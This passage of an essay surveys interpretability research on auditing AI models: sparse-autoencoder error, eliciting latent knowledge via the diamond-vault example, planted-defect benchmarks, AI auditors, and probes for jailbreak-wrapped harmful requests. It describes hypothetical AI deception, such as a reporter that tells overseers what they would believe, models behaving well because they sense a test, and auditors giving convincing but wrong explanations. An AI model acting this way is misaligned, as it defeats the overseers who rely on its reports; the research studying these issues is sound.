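The number of parts involved in even one answer makes this plausible. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) looks for circuits, which are sets of internal parts that account for a model's behaviour on a task. In one experiment, the parts were 425,984 sparse-autoencoder features across the 26 layers of a Gemma model. For each example, the researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt and on an altered version of it, then scored the features that differed for their influence on the answer. Between 10,700 and 31,100 features differed. Most of them probably had very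 little influence, but an auditor who had to read a ten-word label for each would read at least 107,000 words, about the length of a novel.

A tool that looks for a few strong features may also miss a computation spread over many weak ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which an activation during reasoning is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

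Here v₁ is a direction that is present whenever the model reasons. The vector g represents what differs between pieces of reasoning, and it is spread evenly at random over k − 1 other directions. Its squared length is 1 on average, so each of its components in h typically has size b/√(k − 1), which shrinks as k grows.

Suppose a is 1, b is 3, and g is spread over 900 directions, so that each component is about 0.1. An autoencoder that discards anything below 0.5 would keep v₁ and lose nearly all the rest, which makes up nine-tenths of the activation's squared length. It might correctly label v₁ "reasoning", but the auditor would learn only that the model was reasoning, not what it was reasoning about.

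Real activations may not look like this, and having many parts doesn't always rule out a short description. A gas has a vast number of molecules, but an engineer can get most of what she needs from its temperature and pressure. Showing that a computation has no short description would require ruling out every one that anyone might think of. The evidence shows only that current tools haven't found one.

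### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

The gap between an activation and what the tool captures is easier to study because researchers can measure it. For a sparse autoencoder, this gap is called the error, and it is the difference between the activation and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the autoencoders left 6% of the variation unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. An auditor who read and understood every label at layer 22 would still miss about half of the variation in the activations.

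Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked what this missing part consists of. They split each activation x into

x = Sae(x) + Bx + n

where Sae(x) is the autoencoder's reconstruction, Bx is the part of the error that a fixed linear formula can predict from the activation, and n is the remainder, which they call nonlinear error. They estimated B on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. Depending on the autoencoder, the formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error.

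They think the predictable part includes ordinary features that the autoencoder hasn't learned yet. This part shrinks as autoencoders get larger, so more computing power should close some of the gap. When the autoencoders grew with the number of active features held fixed, the nonlinear error stayed about the same in the middle layers of two Gemma models and fell slightly in some other layers. A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

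The nonlinear error affects the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The evidence that it is harder to describe than the predictable part is modest. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. A different kind of tool might describe the nonlinear part better.

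The usual measure of the gap can also badly understate it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that in some models up to 99.9% of the variation lies along a single direction. An autoencoder can get an excellent score by reproducing that direction and little else. One explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction.

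These autoencoders also gave unstable results. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one training run had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. An auditor reading the top features from two runs would have seen almost entirely different lists and might have concluded that the model was incomprehensible. When Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top features matched, which showed that much of the apparent strangeness had come from the tool.

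Tools that describe activations in sentences also miss information. The natural-language autoencoders for Claude models capture 60% to 80% of the variation in activations, and each reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports six Taboo models whose secret words showed up more reliably when the tool was given an activation from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on.

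Longer training doesn't necessarily help, because it rewards whatever makes an activation easier to reconstruct. As training went on, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention how the model had solved a maths problem or to reveal when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful to an auditor may contribute little to reconstruction, so other details replace them. If a description doesn't mention a defect, an auditor therefore can't tell whether the defect was absent from the activation or was left out because it didn't help reconstruction.

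### How describable defects bias a test

A utility test mostly can't detect these problems, because researchers build one from written descriptions of defects. Every defect in such a benchmark is therefore one that people can describe. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues described each behaviour in words before a language model wrote any of the training texts. They then checked each finished model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out the described behaviour.

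The model may still have learned something slightly different from what the researchers wrote. Suppose they plant flattery, and the model learns flatteryₘ. Flatteryₘ is active in nearly all flattering conversations, but also, for no apparent reason, in some accident reports, where it makes the model leave out bad news. The researchers won't notice, because their scenarios are all about flattery.

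Suppose two tools detect flatteryₘ, and a different auditor uses each one. The first tool labels it "flattery". The second gives no label, only a list of 200 texts in which it is active, including the accident reports. A judge then compares the auditors' guesses with the original description. The first auditor writes "the model flatters its users" and gets full marks. The second scores zero for writing that the model does something odd in these 200 texts, although that answer is true and more complete.

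The ranking could easily reverse in a real audit. An auditor who trusted the label would look for undeserved compliments and have no reason to open an accident report. With the list, she would have gone directly to the omitted bad news.

Tuning tools on such a benchmark will tend to make the bias worse. AuditBench's sparse-autoencoder tool discards any position in a text where the active features share no theme, on the grounds that these positions are probably noise. This filter is sensible when the right answer always has a theme, but it would also discard a position where the model was using a concept nobody has a word for.

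Natural-language autoencoders go further, because they always produce ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training objective doesn't require this. The descriptions are readable because the researchers first trained the describing network on summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for drifting too far from that style. Without these measures, training was unstable and might have produced descriptions in a code that people can't read. The tool therefore describes every activation in familiar words, whether or not they fit.

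The size of the bias depends on how many real defects people can describe. If p is that share, then

success in practice = p × (success on describable defects) + (1 − p) × (success on the rest)

A benchmark of planted defects estimates only the success rate on describable defects. Suppose one tool helps auditors find 60% of describable defects and none of the others, while another helps them find 40% of both kinds. The first tool scores much higher on the benchmark, but the second helps auditors find more real defects if fewer than two-thirds of those defects are describable. Nobody knows p, the share of real defects that are describable, and planting more defects can't reveal it.

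Researchers can somewhat widen the range of defects they can plant by using a trigger that is hard to put into words, as the European Space Agency's competition did with its curves. But someone still had to choose those curves, and nobody can plant a defect they can't conceive of. According to Guo and colleagues, researchers can treat an evaluation as a decision problem only if they can define the true state of the world. They can't do this when the defect is one they can't conceive of.

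### The translation problem

Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain why it is hard to train a tool that might avoid these problems by translating whatever the model knows into words people understand. They also explain why it is hard even to tell whether you have such a tool. They call the task eliciting latent knowledge.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then picks a plan whose predicted video looks good. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it while the camera shows a picture of a diamond. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, since it correctly predicts the fake picture. The owners therefore train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and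 answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these:

honest answer = T(z, q)

simulated answer = H(v, q)

Here q is the question, z is the predictor's internal state, and v is the plan and video a person would see. T translates the internal state into human terms, while H computes what a person would believe after watching the video. In every training case people know what happened, so T and H give the same answer and training does not favor T over H. They differ only when a person would be fooled, which is when the owners need the reporter.

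Favouring the simpler reporter is a natural remedy, but it fails when the predictor represents the world too differently from people. T is simpler at first because it only has to look up where the predictor represents the diamond, while H has to imitate a whole human understanding of the world. But H's complexity depends only on people, whereas T may become more complex as the predictor's representations move further from human ones. If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms, T has to contain a definition of "diamond" in terms of atoms. At some point H becomes simpler, and the remedy selects the wrong reporter.

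Another remedy is to use other AI systems to help teach people the predictor's concepts, so that those people can label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that a model may acquire knowledge through ordinary training much more efficiently than anyone can explain it. They are deliberately looking for worst cases and don't argue that every real model will behave this way. They also think that people might quickly recognise a correct translation once they had one, as with the solution to a puzzle.

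An interpretability tool that describes a model's internals in sentences may describe them inaccurately. In a test of whether a model would blackmail an engineer, a natural-language autoencoder's description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check this against the model's real beliefs, but they showed that such descriptions are more common in tests than in real use, and rarer when the prompt is more realistic.

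Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that these results fit another translation equally well. The activation would change in the same way if it encoded only that the prompt looked artificial. A model may be behaving well because it believes it is being tested, so an auditor needs to know whether it believes this or merely registers odd formatting.

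In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested how well true descriptions can be told apart from false ones. The reader was the tool's own second network, which turns text back into activations and, unlike a human auditor, could compare its result with the real activation. It ranked the correct description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the correct description with one claim made false, it ranked the correct one higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 such cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from guessing.

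The experiment covers one trained model, and the "true" accounts were the tool's own descriptions, which may already have contained errors. The experiment also tested the easy version of the problem, because every altered claim was about the conversation, which anyone can read. Denamganaï notes that a researcher who labels claims about the model's plans or intentions as true has either solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge or assumed it away.

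### Strange causes with ordinary effects

Auditors may not need a full translation of a model's internals. The defects people care about have effects that people can describe, such as a stolen password or a wrong dose, even when the cause inside the model is strange. Christiano and colleagues limit their goal in a similar way. They want honest answers to plain questions, such as whether a diamond is in a room, and don't require anyone to understand how a thief fooled a camera.

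This is a good reason to keep using benchmarks of describable behaviour, but it applies less to defects that appear only under strange conditions. Suppose a model leaks passwords in response to 1 prompt in 100,000, and those prompts have nothing in common that a person could name. A tester who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has less than a 10% chance of seeing a single leak. The leak is easy to describe, but the tester would need to know its cause to find it.

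Something like this already happens on a small scale. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim point out that changing one apparently meaningless word in a prompt can completely change a model's response, and that nobody can yet explain why. In the vault example, the effect itself is hidden, so even a plain description like "The diamond is gone" doesn't help an owner whose only evidence is the video.

### Whether networks converge on shared concepts

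A more hopeful reply is that the gap will close by itself. Any system that learns to predict the world well may have to divide it up in much the same way, so better models would end up with concepts people recognise. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reject this view, but they grant that the concepts people and machines share seem to have grown quickly as language models went from barely coherent paragraphs to poems and working code. Other researchers have found counterparts of human concepts, such as king safety, inside chess programs. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which is active in four languages and on a photograph, also fits this view.

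However, a counterpart may match a human concept only roughly, and the sentiment neuron shows the risk of reading too much into a correlation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives some idea of how much a description based on features leaves out. It assumes that activations are combinations of a few features, and tests this by training sparse autoencoders on a range of text and image models. With 8,192 features, of which 128 could be active at once, the remaining error ranged from 0.13 for a text model to 0.32 for an image model. The researchers consider errors of this size small enough for their theory. An auditor might find them too large, because two models could agree on everything the features capture and differ in the rest.

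Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap to widen as machines overtake people, because by definition people don't yet know how to do what a superhuman machine does. This doesn't quite follow, because a machine could outperform people by using familiar concepts faster and with a better memory, as a pocket calculator does. Their other argument, that models still react to tiny input changes that mean nothing to a person, is stronger.

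The word "lack" made both Gemma and Gemini answer briefly, so it had a meaning for both models that it doesn't have for people. Google makes both models, and similar training may fully explain this. But if networks do converge, they may converge on one another's concepts without converging on ours. That would help one AI system audit another, but it would be much less useful to a person.

### Who checks an AI auditor

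Whether something is legible depends on who is reading it. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so it could report what the smaller model couldn't. Similarly, an AI auditor might make sense of 31,000 active features, or use a concept that has no name in any human language.

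Suppose such an auditor examines a new model and reports that the model is safe, for reasons the auditor can't put into human terms. The company has to decide whether to believe the report.

If an AI auditor has found 100 out of 100 planted defects, its failure rate on defects of that kind is probably below 3%. But people chose and described those defects beforehand, so the record is little evidence of how well the auditor finds other kinds, which are the reason for using it.

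Asking the auditor to explain itself brings back the translation problem, because the auditor must now put its own findings into human terms. If its training rewarded explanations that people found convincing in cases they understood, it may have learned to give convincing explanations in cases they don't understand, even when those explanations are wrong.

A second AI auditor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two auditors each miss 10% of defects, 1% of defects get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. Auditors trained on similar data by the same company could well miss the same defects, as Gemma and Gemini shared a meaning for "lack".

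A report that a model is dangerous is much easier to check than a report that it is safe. If the auditor says a model is dangerous, the company can ask for prompts that make it misbehave, run them and look at the results. Nobody has to understand how the auditor found the prompts, provided that people can see and recognise the misbehaviour. A verdict of "safe" comes with no such prompts. A company could therefore reasonably delay a release because of a warning it doesn't understand, but it would need more than an unexplained verdict of "safe" to go ahead.

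## Tests that do not need a verbal explanation

A finding that nobody can put into words may still be testable. An auditor can study examples of what the tool found and see whether she recognises new ones. Engineers can build a detector from what the tool found, or remove it from the model and check whether a fault goes away. People can also use the finding to predict the effect of a prompt edit. Each of these tests gives a score.

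### Chess concepts taught by example

The grandmaster experiment with AlphaZero is the clearest case of learning from examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first described it in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. The final version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that was at least as strong along the preferred continuation at every step:

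minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations at step t of the preferred and the worse continuation. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, makes most of them zero. The researchers chose positions from AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the program, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move.

This produces many directions, most of them useless or already familiar to people, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

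- **Teachability:** they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions where v applied. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A direction passed if this taught the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty:** they tried to rebuild v from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations on its own games, and then from those on grandmasters' games. A direction passed if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed a further 27.1%.

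The novelty filter provides only indirect evidence that people lack a concept, because players might know an idea but avoid it for practical reasons, such as the risk of using it against a human opponent.

In one of the resulting positions, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would attack at once. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

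### Four grandmasters before and after

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

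| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The published standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because these counts and a net gain of 11 puzzles can't give a standard error below about 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain is still unlikely to be luck (p ≈ 0.02), but a test that counts gains and losses and ignores their size gives p ≈ 0.11.

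A bigger weakness is that no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles as a control, although the teachability filter included this control for its students. The grandmasters may have learned only that the obvious move is usually wrong in this kind of test. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, but point out that players at this level look for surprising moves anyway. They present the result as a proof of concept.

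The design is still useful because it tests whether someone has learned a concept without anyone having to define it. The researchers say it isn't clear what two of their puzzles for the same concept have in common, but they could score the answers anyway by comparing them with AlphaZero's moves.

An audit could work in the same way. The imaginary feature flatteryₘ, for example, was active in most flattering conversations and also in some accident reports. An auditor could study 100 texts in which it is active and 100 in which it is not, then sort 100 new texts by whether it is active. A second auditor would get only the label "flattery", and a third would study examples for an unrelated feature, the control that the chess experiment lacked. The auditor with the relevant examples has a fair chance of beating the one with the label, who would get the accident reports wrong.

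If the auditor sorts texts correctly, she can tell when the feature is active, but she may not know what it makes the model do. A stricter test would have her predict the model's replies. We can infer little from the chess result about how many machine concepts people could learn this way, because the experiment used only concepts that another network had learned from a few examples.

### Probes for harmful requests

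If the goal is to catch a known problem, a person doesn't have to learn the concept at all. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes

score = w · h + b

where h is an activation and researchers fit w and b to labelled examples. The probe can work well even if nobody can say what w represents.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well linear probes and probes built on sparse autoencoders detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to comply. They also made some alarming requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples. The main test used 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks and harmless wrappers that were not in the training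 data.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the autoencoder to help on the new data, because a probe that used only a few features should have been less likely to pick up accidental patterns if the autoencoder had isolated the concepts that matter.

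Part of the reason is that the autoencoder loses relevant information. A linear probe trained on its reconstructions had an AUROC 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when tested on familiar data, and 0.048 lower on new data.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because it had already helped the linear probe by revealing a flaw in the data. One of the autoencoder's best features for separating the two classes responded to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, whereas the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. A linear probe trained on the uncleaned data might have relied on them, but the researchers didn't report how much the cleaning helped.

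### A broader test of probing

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) ran a similar comparison on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a headline had been on a newspaper's front page. They tested whether adding autoencoder probes to a set of five standard methods would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, so that the autoencoder would not get credit for lucky test results.

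With plenty of clean data, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The probes also gave no meaningful benefit when examples were few, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks with altered test data, plain logistic regression usually did better.

One positive result shrank when the researchers improved the baseline. At first, each probe read only the last token of a text, and autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of the tasks. When they could use each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6% of the 60 tasks in this comparison, but the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. Once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the autoencoder probes won on 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that positive and negative results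 in this area needn't contradict each other, because the studies differ in their baselines, in how they combine tokens, and in which features they select.

Later work has mostly found the same gap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known. Linear probes detected these features with an F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder design. F1 combines the share of real cases caught with the share of detections that are correct. Messy language data therefore doesn't fully explain the autoencoders' poor results. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a newer design that beats older autoencoders on one benchmark but is only marginally better on the 113 tasks.

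There are some reasonable objections. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues that most evaluations used clean labels and test data similar to the training data, and so may undervalue autoencoders. This applies only partly to Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested wrong labels and, on only eight tasks, test data that differed from the training data. Another objection, from a comment in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, is that using the same layer for every task could hurt a probe that uses a few features more than one that reads the whole activation.

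Marks, one of the researchers behind the auditing game with four teams, thinks this is the wrong test. He argues that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe, because classifiers that use a few understandable concepts don't necessarily generalise better. He also doesn't count a linear probe as an interpretability tool when people use only its verdict. I think he is right about this, but it isn't a reason to use the autoencoder as a detector, because a company that wants to block harmful requests should use whatever blocks them best.

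### Good scores from the wrong cue

A detector that nobody understands can rely on a cue that happens to work in the test, and for harmful requests the obvious cue is alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) checked for this by comparing probes on four models with a classifier that saw only the text. The training prompts came from a set in which alarming words appear in both harmless and harmful requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?".

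| | Same set, new types of prompt | Prompts from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier, AUROC | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Probes on four models, AUROC | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.84 |

The probes clearly detected more than the wording, but their advantage was smaller on the second set and close to zero for one model. At their default threshold, they flagged at most 3% of ordinary requests but 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

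Another problem is that AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks requests, but a filter also needs a cut-off. When Tsatsos set the cut-off to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first set, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second. These probes were trained on only 450 prompts, so they may be weaker than Google DeepMind's probe, but a company would still have to check its cut-off on its own traffic.

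The probes were more robust to changes in the model. Tsatsos applied each one unchanged to two later models trained from the original. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on the first set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC, so an engineer who looked only at the angle might have discarded a probe that still worked.

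### Removing what the tool points to

A repair test goes a step further and asks whether acting on a tool's output fixes the fault. In the invented pneumonia case, the engineer could blank out the hospital stamps in the training data, retrain the model and test it on X-rays from a hospital it has never seen. She would need to check three things:

1. The model makes fewer mistakes on the new X-rays.
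2. It does about as well as before at everything else.
3. Blanking out some other corner of the images doesn't help just as much.

The second check matters because a crude repair can remove a fault by breaking the model. For example, a repair could remove age bias from a model's medical answers by making it refuse every medical question. The third matters because a successful edit doesn't show that a tool found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders were about as good at editing facts as normal ones.

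A small repair by Kantamneni and colleagues shows how the method works, although they repaired a probe rather than the language model itself. One of their autoencoder probes detected whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room", but it did badly when they translated the sentences into French. They suspected that some of its eight features were irrelevant to the task and only happened to fit the training data. One language model labelled the features and another ranked them by relevance. The top feature was about mentions of living rooms, and the bottom one was about materials for scientific experiments. The researchers then removed features, starting with the least relevant, and tested each smaller probe on the French sentences.

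Cutting the probe down to its best feature raised AUROC by 0.024 on the French sentences and by 0.052 on altered data for a task about logical entailment. For a third task, recognising politicians, the paper reports a rise of 0.077 but concludes that the probe needed all eight features, which makes sense only if the score fell.

The repair helped a little, but most of the fault remained. The living-room feature alone scored 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones, which means the probe with all eight features had scored about 0.62 in French. Irrelevant features, the researchers' first diagnosis, couldn't be the main cause. So they translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French.

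The experiment used verbal labels to decide which features to remove, but the score doesn't depend on whether they were correct. If every label had been wrong and the probe had still improved on the French sentences, the repair would have been just as good. The experiment had no control that removed features at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the ranking and how much from having fewer features.

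### Repairing the model itself

Repairs to language models are harder to judge. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that removing certain directions found with sparse autoencoders made a model more resistant to harmful inputs without reducing its general reasoning ability, which covers the first two checks. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) offers a useful design for the second check. The researchers choose features linked to demographic bias on one task, such as guessing race from names, and switch them off, then measure the effect on that task, on related tasks such as linking race to professions, and on control tasks. A precise repair should also reduce bias on the related tasks without affecting the control tasks.

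A repair can fail even when the tool pointed to the right place. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate after an earlier one is removed. Some neurons in late layers normally counteract an earlier component and do so less once it is removed, so part of the behaviour remains. A repair test can therefore underrate a tool, especially if the researchers remove one component at a time.

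Retraining avoids some of this, and it lets the tool output a list of training examples instead of a description. Influence functions, for example, estimate how much each training example helps or harms a model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites robotics work in which researchers used influence functions to find harmful demonstrations, and achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original training data, without having to explain what was wrong with the rest. The natural control is a robot trained on a random third of the same data.

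### Faults without labels

Both kinds of test start from a fault that someone has already noticed. Researchers can't train a probe without examples of the fault, and they can't tell whether a repair worked without measuring the fault before and after. A company with excellent detectors for known faults has therefore learned almost nothing about the faults no one has noticed.

Finding the sixth usually requires someone to notice something odd in the data, as the DeepMind team did with the question marks. Sparse autoencoders may have an advantage here that probing scores don't measure. But Kantamneni and colleagues showed that an ordinary probe can reveal a similar accident. In their task of telling human writing from ChatGPT's, the AI's texts more often ended in a full stop. They first noticed this through an autoencoder feature, but a plain probe run over 2.8 million tokens of other text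 also responded most strongly to punctuation. With either method, a person had to see the pattern and understand why it was a problem.

Marks thinks that discovering unexpected faults makes up only about 35% of interpretability's potential value. He sees more value in addressing faults that people know about but can't isolate with data. One of his examples is the translation problem, in which no set of labels can separate a model's honest answers from answers that merely match what people believe. Someone who understood the features involved might still be able to remove the right one. SHIFT, the method for making a classifier ignore gender, was meant to demonstrate this, since it doesn't need examples labelled by gender. Marks accepts that the demonstration is less convincing because simply deleting gendered words also works.

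In reply to Marks, another researcher doubted that the problem would arise often, because a company willing to invest heavily in interpretability could put the same effort into collecting better data. That is probably right for gender and professions, where anyone can write more biographies, but much less convincing for the diamond in the vault, where the labelers would be watching the same faked video.
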